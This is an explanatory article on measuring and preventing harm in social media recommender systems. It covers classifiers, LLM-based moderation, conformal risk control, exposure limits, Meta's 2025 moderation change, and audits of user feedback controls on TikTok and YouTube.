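The answers improved a model that predicted whether people would come back the next day. Accuracy rose from 78% to 83%, and from 73% to 76% for users with little recorded activity. Answers about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

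The team then trained a model to predict the answers and added it to the ranking, which boosted videos with a predicted probability of a positive answer above 0.76 and demoted those below 0.38. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. The paper's text gives these figures as percentage points, but its table gives them as percentage changes, which is more plausible for events this rare. The model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, so the falls in reports and "not interested" taps aren't independent evidence that people were better off.

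The 2025 version described the measure as a way to capture long-term satisfaction. In the 2026 version, Bakhshi and colleagues more carefully say that next-day visits and a 14-day test don't establish longer-term value to users.

A longer test of retention still wouldn't measure harm, because compulsive use would count as excellent retention. Someone with an eating disorder may truthfully answer "very likely" after a diet video and come back the next day for more. The model would correctly predict the visit and boost the video. Return visits are more informative about low-quality content, which tends to drive people away, but they don't measure harm to anyone other than the viewer.

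### Crediting cumulative harm to single items

A ranking model scores one item at a time, so it needs an estimate of how much harm each item adds. Harm that builds up over many impressions is hard to divide among items. Suppose a person's eating disorder gets worse in any week with more than 20 diet videos, and the feed shows 30. Removing any one of them would have changed nothing, so testing the videos one at a time would make each look harmless. If the person reports the thirtieth, a system that attributes the harm to the item on screen will penalise a video no worse than the other 29. Attributing the harm to everything the person watched that week would also penalise football and cooking videos.

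Data from many users can link the harm to the diet videos rather than the football, because people who got worse will have watched more diet videos. But a recommender shows more diet videos to people who already seek them out, so a simple comparison mixes up the effect of the videos with the illness that led people to watch them.

Mann and colleagues cite a bandit problem, studied by Cesa-Bianchi and others, in which the learner receives only the combined loss from its last several actions. A recommender faces much the same difficulty when harm is cumulative. One way to address this is to measure the effect of a policy instead of an item. The operator could set different weekly limits on diet videos for randomly chosen groups, keep the limits in place for two months, and then compare how people in each group are doing.

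With results for several limits, the operator could also see how risk rises with the number of videos and penalize each impression by the risk it adds. If the risk after n videos were n² ÷ 100,000 (again illustrative), the first video would add 0.001 percentage points and the fifty-first about 0.1, a hundred times as much. The penalty for a video would then depend on what the person had already seen, so it couldn't be a fixed score for each item.

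Success has to be measured cumulatively too. Li and colleagues simulated YouTube users over 30 rounds of recommendations and recorded both the change in harmful recommendations from start to end and the total across all rounds. The two can differ a lot. A feed with 15% harmful items for the first 20 rounds and 5% for the last 10 has more than twice the total of a feed with 5% throughout, though both end at the same rate.

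Averages across users can hide the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change overall may be a 10% change for one user in ten. They describe a 2021 study of a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users with the most of it, instead of lowering the average. An operator can set such a target without deciding which video caused the harm, though someone still has to define "unhealthy".

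## Acting before anyone complains

An operator who waits for complaints learns about an item from people it has already hurt. The operator can instead act before launching a feature, before showing an item, while only a few people have seen it, or before one person has seen too much of it. Acting early relies on predicting harm, so the operator will also restrict some things that would have done none.

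### Before a launch

The earliest way to prevent harm is to review a new feature before anyone uses it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to assess the serious risks of their services at least once a year, and again before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover the design of the recommender and possible harm to children, public health, elections and people's physical and mental wellbeing. The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

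The European Commission has begun to reject assessments that are too general. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) gives the example of Temu, an online marketplace that the Commission fined €200 million. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not examined whether its own recommender promoted illegal products. In a preliminary finding, the Commission also called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence about how many of them use Facebook and Instagram.

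A written assessment can miss effects that appear only when people use the feature, so operators also test changes on a small share of users. Complaints from a short test may be too few or too late to be useful. Pinterest instead estimates how much rule-breaking content each version of its feed shows. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, a 2026 paper on the system, explains that using a language model to label a separate sample for every version would cost too much. The paper describes how Pinterest uses one daily sample from the whole platform to calibrate a cheaper measure, which it applies to about 100 experiments a day.

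A simple version of this approach sorts impressions by a classifier's risk score. The language model's labels show what share of each group breaks the rules, and the analyst only has to count how many impressions of each kind a new feed produces. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Risk score | Share that breaks the rules | Impressions, current feed | Impressions, new feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 95% | 94% |
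| Medium | 2% | 4% | 4.5% |
| High | 30% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Estimated total | | 0.48% | 0.63% |

The new feed would show about a third more rule-breaking content, and the operator could find this out before anyone complained. But like any estimate based on a surrogate, this one assumes that a given classifier score means the same thing in both feeds. If the new feed promotes a type of bad content that the classifier scores as low risk, the estimate will hardly change.

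### Scoring items before anyone sees them

A content classifier estimates the probability that an item belongs to a category, such as graphic violence. Engineers usually train it on examples that reviewers have labelled, then test it on other labelled examples. Precision and recall are defined as they are for complaints, except that they measure the classifier's flags.

Platforms have used these scores in ranking for years. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Meta's 2020 experiments, a chronological feed raised the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram compared with the normal ranking, which included quality scores. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with reducing nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026.

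Large models handle context better than older classifiers but take much more compute to run. In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how TikTok deals with this in two stages. A first model that needs little compute compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and filters out the 97.5% that look least like them. A larger model that can process both images and text then examines the rest. Engineers restrict its answer to "yes" or "no" and convert the probabilities it gives those two words into a risk score.

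The larger model did worse than TikTok's older type of classifier until engineers trained it on moderation examples. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, then reached 61%, compared with 37% for the older type. If precision and recall were both 61%, about four in ten flagged videos would be harmless, and the model would miss about four in ten harmful ones. In live tests on 12 kinds of problem, the system acted on 41% more videos, and precision rose by 19%.

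The F1 figure covers only videos that passed the first stage, so it leaves out everything that stage wrongly discarded. Suppose 5,000 of a million new videos break the rules and the first stage passes on 90% of those 5,000. The other 500 never reach the larger model. A new kind of harmful video is especially likely to be missed because it resembles nothing in the bank, although staff can add an example as soon as they find one.

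A classifier can also learn from complaints and then judge videos nobody has complained about. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for Kuaishou. The team collected videos with more than 30 reports, videos that over half of users disliked, and videos with mostly negative comments, along with videos from a high-quality queue that nobody had reported and almost nobody disliked. Moderators labelled the examples, and a large model wrote an explanation for each label. The team then trained a smaller model to describe a new video, reason about it and choose a label. They can update this model daily as new violations appear.

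In tests on live users, the system reduced the rate of video reports by 20%. That is a much larger effect than most in this field, but the system had learned from reports. It can also miss some harms that people don't complain about. A diet video that nobody reports or dislikes could end up among the acceptable examples unless a moderator recognises the danger. The benchmark is also easier than everyday moderation because the team kept only 1,000 videos whose labels were consistent.

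### Language models that rate posts

An operator can describe a category to a language model and ask it to rate posts, without collecting thousands of examples for each category. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) does this for the values that posts express. On 4,503 posts from Twitter/X, each labelled by at least three people, the model's ratings were generally closer to the consensus than an individual annotator's. For one value, independent thought, the two were equally close. Agreement with the consensus is a reasonable test of how well a model identifies what a post expresses, but it can miss errors on posts that only a minority understands, such as coded insults.

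Predicting how a post will affect someone is harder. *Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible* (2026) compares models' judgements with readers' responses to posts that lead people to compare themselves with others. Language models could write such posts but failed to detect them. Complaints probably miss much of the harm that these posts do to teenagers, as Instagram's survey suggested, and an operator can't assume that a language model will detect the harm that they miss. The research used only text, but much of the effect on Instagram presumably comes from pictures.

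The share of a model's flags that are correct may also differ between countries. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tests four models against human labels on 300 videos, 100 each from France, Italy and Sweden. The ratio of harmful to harmless videos was about 1:4 in France, 1:2 in Sweden and 1:1 in Italy. Suppose, for illustration, that a model catches 90% of harmful videos and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in every country. In Italy 90% of its flags would be correct, but in France only 69%. An operator who checked the model only in Italy would underestimate how often its flags were wrong in France.

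To check a model, staff compare its answers with a gold set, a collection of examples that experts have labelled carefully. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how Pinterest uses such sets and tests how far labelling errors affect its estimates. The standard correction, borrowed from medical screening, is:

true share = (share flagged - false alarm rate) ÷ (recall - false alarm rate)

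If a model flags 1.5% of impressions, has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless impressions, the true share of harmful impressions is about 0.56%. If the false alarm rate were 1.2%, the true share would be only 0.34%. The gold set therefore needs many harmless examples. Even with 10,000 of them, the standard error on a 1% false alarm rate is 0.1 percentage points.

A model has little time to judge posts in a live feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), rating posts with GPT-5 took several minutes, and the paper suggests training smaller models instead. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which tested alternative rankings on real social media feeds, gave each algorithm half a second. It also had to keep uncaptioned photos and videos in their original positions because the algorithms had no text to judge. A platform has more time because it can score each item once,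 when someone uploads it. That works for general judgements, such as whether a video shows violence, but not for predicting the effect on a particular viewer.

Even an imperfect classifier can find harms that complaints miss. It can flag a post that exposes a stranger's address before any viewer has seen it, and it doesn't depend on a child knowing how to report harm. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them before a user reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). People who look for such material are unlikely to report it. In 2025, Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements, 92% of them before a report, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Both percentages cover only the content Meta acted on,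 so neither measures how much it missed.

### Setting a limit on unwanted items

An operator using a risk score must still choose a cutoff. Conformal risk control sets the cutoff so that the expected share of unwanted items stays below a chosen limit. De Toni and colleagues applied it to recommendations, using clicks on Kuaishou's "Do not recommend" and "Report" buttons as the sign that a video was unwanted.

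The method starts with a score for each user-item pair, where a higher score means the user is more likely to welcome the item. This can be the recommender's own relevance score or a prediction that the user won't flag the item. The system drops every item scoring below a threshold λ and recommends the best of the rest.

To choose λ, the operator uses a calibration set, which consists of past data that played no part in training the model. For each possible threshold, the operator works out what share of each user's recommendations that user had flagged, then takes the average, R(λ). The method chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

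n ÷ (n + 1) × R(λ) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of users in the calibration set and α is the limit. The second term allows for the worst case, in which the next user flags every recommendation. With 999 users and a limit of 1%, the average in the calibration set has to be no more than about 0.9%. Suppose the data look like this (illustrative numbers):

| Threshold | Average share flagged | Meets the 1% limit? |
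|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6% | No |
| 0.4 | 1.1% | No |
| 0.6 | 0.8% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | Yes |

The operator would choose 0.6, because 0.8 would remove more items than necessary. With only 99 users, the second term alone would use up the whole 1%, so the operator would need a threshold at which nobody in the calibration set had flagged anything.

Removing items can leave too few to fill the feed. De Toni and colleagues show that for some data the only way to meet the limit is to recommend nothing. They therefore fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched for more than a minimum share of their length and didn't flag.

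They tested this on KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, using 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than three million interactions. They trained on 70% of the single viewings, calibrated on 15% and tested on the remaining 15%, with lists of 20 videos. The method met its targets with all four scoring models. Simply removing videos sharply reduced ranking quality, while replacing them preserved more of it. Both approaches lost some new videos that users would have wanted.

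Two of the scoring models learned from negative feedback as well as positive, yet they needed more replacements than the other two. De Toni and colleagues suggest that there was too little negative feedback for these models to learn much from it. The limit did not hold when the researchers set no minimum viewing time for replacements, because people flagged some videos only on the second viewing. It held once the researchers excluded videos with no viewing time the first time.

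The guarantee applies to an average across users, so a limit of 1% would still allow one user in a hundred to receive nothing but unwanted videos. The guarantee also requires future users and items to resemble those in the calibration set. A redesigned report button, a coordinated campaign or a new kind of scam could break that condition, and the operator would have to recalibrate. People who report a lot have a disproportionate effect on the threshold, which can make the system remove more than it needs to for everyone else. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds for users with enough data.

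The method's main limitation is that it limits only the content people flag, which is only part of what harms them. The replacement rule could make some harm worse. If someone with an eating disorder watches diet videos to the end and never flags them, the system will class those videos as safe and may show them again. An operator could apply the same mathematics to reviewers' judgements of harm instead of flags, but would need a large calibration set of reviewed recommendations.

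### Showing new items to a few people first

An operator can limit the damage from wrong predictions by showing a new item to a small audience first and widening the audience only if nothing goes wrong. The size of the first audience matters a lot because complaints are rare.

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 new videos, of which 100 are harmful. Viewers complain about harmful videos once in 1,000 impressions and about ordinary ones once in 10,000. The platform holds a video for review if it draws a set number of complaints from its first audience. (All these numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that complaints arrive at once.)

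| First audience per video | Complaints needed to hold it | Harmful videos held | Ordinary videos held | Impressions of harmful videos during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63 | 942 | 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 88 | 142 | 500,000 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 100 | 11 | 2,000,000 |

A small trial exposes fewer people to harmful videos, but it misses more than a third of those videos and holds back many ordinary ones. A large trial sorts the videos almost perfectly, but only after showing the harmful ones two million times. Classifiers can improve this trade-off by scoring each video's risk. The operator could give high-risk videos a smaller first audience and a lower threshold for review, and let low-risk videos spread sooner.

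The result of a trial also depends on who sees the video first. A recommender would normally show a new video to people likely to enjoy it, such as the creator's fans, who may be the least likely to complain. A random sample of adult users would give a less biased warning, and surveying some of them would produce more responses than waiting for reports. These steps don't help much with scams or slow harms, because those complaints will arrive after the trial ends.

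Trials also delay posts that people need quickly, such as flood warnings, so an operator might exempt trusted emergency services. In other emergencies, acting too slowly is the greater danger. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* examines three Facebook posts that supported violence during riots in the United Kingdom in summer 2024. The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, found that Meta did not designate the country a high-risk location until 6 August, after all three posts had appeared.

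### Limiting what one person sees

Checking items one at a time can't prevent harm that comes from seeing too many of them. To prevent that, the operator has to track how much each person has seen and limit it, especially for the people who have seen the most.

Ashudeep Singh and colleagues pursued this aim in their 2020 workshop paper on YouTube's most exposed users, mentioned earlier. They used a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR). At the 5% level, it is the average exposure to unhealthy content among the 5% of users with the most exposure. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the system learns to maximise positive feedback while keeping cumulative exposure to such content within a limit.

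The choice of measure matters. Suppose 95 of every 100 users see two unhealthy videos a week and the other five see 60.

| Policy | Typical user | Heaviest 5% | Average | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 60 | 4.9 | 60 |
| Remove them for typical users | 0 | 60 | 3.0 | 60 |
| Halve them for the heaviest users | 2 | 30 | 3.4 | 30 |

The second policy does best on average, but it does nothing for the people at greatest risk. An operator who used CVaR instead of the average would prefer the third.

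Cunningham and colleagues describe the work by Singh and colleagues as a change to YouTube's recommender, but the published results come from simulated film viewers, so the effect on real people is unknown. Protecting the worst-off users usually lowers the average result. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) found this in personalised advertising, where methods that improved the worst outcomes got fewer clicks overall.

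Later research has extended the idea, though mostly to outcomes other than harm. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023) uses CVaR to improve recommendations for the least satisfied users. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts someone as harmed if an action leaves them worse off than a baseline alternative would have. This definition would catch a feed that helps most people but hurts a few, even if those few were not the worst off to begin with. But nobody can observe how the same person would have fared with the alternative feed, so the method has to estimate it.

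The heaviest 5% are also not always the most vulnerable. Ten diet videos may do more harm to a teenager with an eating disorder than 60 do to a professional cook. A platform could set stricter limits for known groups, most easily by age. To set limits based on health, it would have to infer who is ill, which is intrusive, and it would sometimes be wrong. Letting people set their own limits avoids this but won't help those who don't think they have a problem.

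### Meta's decision to wait for reports

In January 2025 Meta cut back on acting before users complained. Its automated systems had looked for any violation of its rules on Facebook and Instagram. Meta refocused them on illegal content and severe violations, and would generally wait for someone to report a post before acting on less severe ones. It also required more confidence before removing anything automatically.

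Zuckerberg said that the filters mistakenly took down too much content. He called the change a trade-off that meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff". According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Meta kept one exception for teenagers, a vulnerable group, and would still hide harmful content such as bullying from them without waiting for a report.

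Some critics of Meta agreed with part of its reasoning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the admission that automated flagging had caused many errors, including heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, but strongly condemned the looser rules on hateful speech announced at the same time. The Oversight Board said that Meta had acted hastily and had published nothing about whether it first reviewed the effects on human rights. It asked Meta to examine whether reducing automated detection would do more harm in some countries, particularly those at war or in crisis.

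Meta has since published figures on errors and on the prevalence of rule-breaking content. The table combines figures from the first-quarter report, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and the two 2026 reports already mentioned.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | Halved in the US | About 0.09% |
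| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief surge caused by a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

By mid-2025 Meta had cut mistakes in the US by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). This doesn't necessarily mean its decisions became more accurate, since a company that removes half as much will make half as many mistakes at the same level of accuracy. The global share of removals that were mistaken is better evidence, and it has fallen, though by less than the US figure might suggest.

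Violent and graphic content on Facebook now gets about three times the share of views it did before the change. We can't attribute all of this rise to the new policy. Meta said that its work to reduce mistakes contributed to the first increase. It attributed the jump in the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in how its reviewers label samples, and the rise in 2026 to world events. Most other categories stayed roughly level. SMEX, a digital rights group, objects that the looser rules also changed what counts as a violation. A post that Meta now allows no longer counts toward prevalence, even if it hurts people as much as before.

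The Center for Countering Digital Hate looked for the effect from outside Meta, using language models to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). But total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started to recommend more political content. As a share of comments, abuse rose by about 28% and threats by about two thirds.

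Those increases are still serious, and the politicians received all the threats, whatever share they made up. However, Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the study had no comparison group and that its classification was only about 79% accurate. Meta questioned the findings and said its own data showed stable levels of hate speech throughout 2025.

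The same article gives the most direct evidence on whether reports can replace detection. Automated removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if a fifth of the earlier removals were mistakes and all the later ones were correct, Meta still made 10.8 million fewer correct automated removals. Some of that content may have been allowed under the looser rules. But user reports rose by far less than automated removals fell, as we would expect when so few people report what upsets them.

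### The cost of acting early

Whether to act on a prediction depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, H the harm that restricting it would prevent, and C the cost of restricting a harmless item. Acting does more good than harm on average if:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should act once the probability of harm reaches 1%, but if the two are equally bad, it should wait until the probability passes 50%. This supports Meta's decision to treat severe and mild violations differently, but not necessarily its decision to wait for a report in the milder cases. When a classifier assigns a 95% probability that a comment is bullying, that is better evidence than most single complaints.

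False alarms harm particular people. The Oversight Board describes a drag artist whose video Instagram removed because it contained a word Meta treats as a slur, although Meta's rules allow people to use the word about themselves. The Board noted that such errors can affect people's livelihoods as well as their freedom of expression. Classifiers can repeat such a mistake across thousands of posts before anyone notices, whereas a mistaken user report usually concerns one post.

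Appeals can correct some errors if the reviewer can spot the mistake. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that when people lose their Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake, another AI system often handles their appeal. Meta plans to use language models for most of its content review by the end of 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). An appeal will probably fail if the model reviewing it is prone to the same mistake as the model that made the original decision.

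Operators can make a false alarm less harmful by choosing a milder response, such as a warning screen, a smaller first audience or a lower place in the ranking. Under the formula, they can then act at a lower probability. But creators, who can appeal a removal because they know about it, may never learn that a classifier has demoted their posts. Operators who rely on demotion should tell creators about it and let them challenge it.

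The dispute over who should judge harm applies to classifiers as much as to complaints, because no formula determines what is harmful and somebody has to write the definition that reviewers or a language model will use. A single definition of "hateful" or "unhealthy" applies one view to everyone, whereas complaints come from many people with different views. When people reasonably disagree, as they do about much political speech, an operator has a stronger case for leaving a post up and letting each user decide whether to see more like it. That case is much weaker when the person at risk is a child or someone who will never see the post.

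## Testing whether harm has fallen

An operator who has retrained a model, raised a weight or started to restrict risky items will want to know whether the change helped. Finding out requires answering three questions, each with its own test.

| Question | Test that answers it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system respond to feedback? | Compare recommendations to users or test accounts that differ in one action | Whether people meet fewer unwanted items overall |
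| Do complaints fall? | Randomly assign users to the old or new system and compare complaint rates | Whether harm fell too |
| Does harm fall? | Use the same random assignment, but compare audited exposure to harm or people's own accounts of it | Effects on people outside the test |

### Changing one action in a simulation

Ordinary logs don't show how a recommender responds to a dislike. Someone who dislikes a cooking video will probably skip the next few as well, so a later drop in cooking videos could be a response to the dislike or to the skips. At Google, Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by simulating users.

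Each simulated user went through 49 recommended items, behaving at random. At the fiftieth, the researchers split the simulation into two branches with identical histories. In one branch the user watched the item for a long time. In the other the user watched it for just as long and then disliked it. The researchers then checked what share of the next recommendations came from the same group of similar content as the fiftieth item, or from the same creator:

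responsiveness = (similar share after a dislike - similar share without one) ÷ similar share without one

If 10% of recommendations were similar without the dislike and 4% with it, the result would be -60%. The table gives the results from 2,000 simulations.

| Use of dislikes in the retrieval model | Similar content | Same creator |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | No response | No response |
| As an input only | -22.7% | -22.8% |
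| As an input and as training labels | -60.8% | -64.1% |

The model in the last row, which used the "not-to-recommend" loss, had a much smaller effect on complaints from real users. The dislike rate fell by only 2.44% in the live test described earlier.

One likely reason is that most dislikes concern something the user hasn't rejected before. If only 5% of dislikes were repeat objections to similar items (an illustrative figure), removing 60% of those would lower the total by 3%. The simulation also tested the retrieval model alone, without the later stages that already responded to dislikes. It covered only one step, so it doesn't show whether the model still avoids similar items a hundred videos later.

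### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Researchers outside a company can't split a simulation inside its software, but Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) did something similar on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They created software-controlled accounts, then copied one account's viewing history to others by replaying the data the app would have sent. In a check, the feeds of four cloned accounts contained about as many cooking videos as the original's.

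The experiment had three phases of 200 videos each and covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through TikTok's main feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest. Videos on the topic made up 89 of the 200 for both cooking and betting, and 76 for fitness. An account that skipped everything received 17 cooking videos and three on each of the other topics.

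In the second phase, clones of these accounts signalled that they had lost interest. Some skipped videos on the topic within two seconds, while others watched them and then tapped "Not Interested". A preliminary test on cooking also included clones that kept watching. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for these clones, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in an unpersonalised feed.

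The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. The button reduced topic videos significantly more than skipping did in three of the five cooking runs, three of the fitness runs and four of the betting runs.

In the third phase, some accounts kept rejecting the topic while others started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its counterpart.

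| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

A relapse isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who watches cooking videos again may have changed their mind. It is more worrying when a person is trying to stop gambling and gives in once or twice. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, argues in Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* that a button breaches the EU's Digital Services Act if it doesn't work as described. TikTok had not commented when the article appeared.

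Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would see effects of the same size. Their accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything, followed nobody and had only one interest. The accounts also rejected videos more persistently than most people would, and they didn't take up a new interest. Each relapse result comes from comparing just two accounts, so chance differences between their feeds could create a relapse or hide one.

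Audits like this also go out of date. When researchers tried to repeat earlier studies for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), the findings changed significantly, and they had to keep adapting their code as the platform changed. Results may also depend on the topic. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well several recommendation models follow explicit guidance and found persistent resistance with "long-tail" content, the many items that few people watch. An auditor should therefore repeat the test regularly and include some obscure topics.

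### Why Mozilla reached a harsher verdict

In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an experiment on YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or nothing in the control group. Research assistants then judged whether the two videos in each of about 40,000 pairs, a rejected video and a later recommendation, were too similar.

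According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, even YouTube's best control prevented fewer than half of these bad recommendations. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested the same controls in August 2022 with 140 software-run accounts and got very different results.

| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented, Mozilla | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage, Liu and colleagues |
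|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

Much of the gap probably arises because people and software use the controls differently. Each software-run account watched 40 videos on a topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, and then repeated one kind of rejection up to 40 times, doing nothing else in between. Mozilla's volunteers chose which videos to reject and may have gone on watching similar ones, which YouTube would have counted as continued interest. Liu and colleagues also point out that the volunteers could still use YouTube's own buttons. If people in the control group did so, their recommendations would have improved too, shrinking the difference between the groups.

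The two studies also covered different parts of YouTube. The 88% applies only to the homepage. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on the videos that YouTube suggests beside the one playing. Mozilla counted recommendations in both places and also found the controls less effective for these suggested videos than on the homepage.

Mozilla's percentages come from pairs of videos that its researchers selected because they were likely to be similar. *Meager and inadequate* estimates that only about 2.3% of all recommendations in the control group were too similar to a rejected video. Mozilla judged the controls harshly because it compared them with what people might expect, and someone who rejects footage of a war doesn't expect to see more of it a week later. Kaplan and colleagues likewise accept that a statistically significant change on TikTok may still disappoint users.

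Software-run accounts show what a control can achieve when someone uses it persistently, while a field experiment shows what people get from it in practice. A control can't help people who don't know it exists, and in a survey of US adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% were unaware of YouTube's "Not interested" button.

### Measuring exposure to harmful videos

These audits count videos on a topic, whether or not the topic is harmful. Li and colleagues counted harmful videos instead, using simulated YouTube users. They tested software that reorders recommendations on the user's own device, without YouTube's cooperation.

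Each simulated user first watched about 100 videos, of which none, a quarter or half were harmful. In each of the 30 rounds that followed, a classifier scored YouTube's recommendations from their titles and descriptions. For some users, the software moved the riskiest videos to the bottom of the list (downranking). For others, it swapped every video the classifier flagged for a random harmless one (replacement). A third group saw the original list. The user then chose a video, with each position 10% less likely to be chosen than the one above it, and that choice influenced YouTube's next recommendations. The three viewing histories, three versions of the list and two parts of YouTube made 18 combinations, each with 1,000 simulated users.

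The researchers counted harmful videos in the list YouTube sent, before their software altered it, so any reduction means YouTube had begun to recommend fewer harmful videos. The table shows harmful videos as a share of recommendations in the final round.

| | Original list | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 8.48% | 8.13% | 7.00% |
| Suggestions beside a video | 0.93% | 0.84% | 0.64% |

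Downranking cut the homepage figure by about 17%. Among users with no harmful videos in their history, the harmful share rose by 2.5 percentage points over the 30 rounds with the original list, but by 0.8 points with downranking. Li and colleagues suggest that replacement did worse because the random videos were unrelated to the user's interests, which made YouTube's later recommendations less predictable.

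The results don't show which harms fell. The researchers divided harmful videos into physical harm (such as self-injury, eating disorders and dangerous challenges), sexual harm, and hate and harassment. Neither method had a significant effect on any one type. The researchers attribute the overall improvement mainly to a drop in physical harm, but their figures for each type are shares of harmful videos, not of all recommendations. Among users with no harmful history who saw the original list, physical harm fell from 69% to 54% of the harmful videos on the homepage, while harmful videos rose from roughly 5% to 7.5% of recommendations. Physical harm therefore rose slightly, from about 3.5% to 4% of everything YouTube recommended.

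The classifier is another weak point, because it both guided the software and measured the outcome. If it missed a type of harm, the software would not remove those videos and the results would not count them. It also wrongly flagged 22 of 280 harmless videos (about 8%) in a test. Its false alarm rate on ordinary recommendations must be lower, since it flagged fewer than 1% of the suggestions beside videos, but false alarms could still account for much of the homepage figure. An operator who copies this design should have people review a sample of the final recommendations, as in the audit described earlier.

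### How many impressions a test needs

Simulated users can't be hurt, so an operator also has to test the change on real people. Random assignment makes the old and new systems comparable, but complaints are so rare that the test has to be very large. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) gives a common rule of thumb:

n = 16 × σ² ÷ θ²

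Here n is the number of observations needed in each group, σ² is the variance of a single observation, and θ is the smallest difference the test should detect. The 16 is rounded up from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, which follows from the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size θ.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the variance is p × (1 - p), where p is its probability. Suppose users complain about 0.1% of impressions and the operator wants to detect a relative fall of 2%, which is a difference of 0.00002:

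n = 16 × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.00002² = about 40 million impressions in each group

The same 2% change is much easier to detect in a common action.

| Event | Share of impressions (illustrative) | Impressions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 5% | 760,000 |
| Complaint | 0.1% | 40 million |
| Rarer complaint | 0.01% | 400 million |

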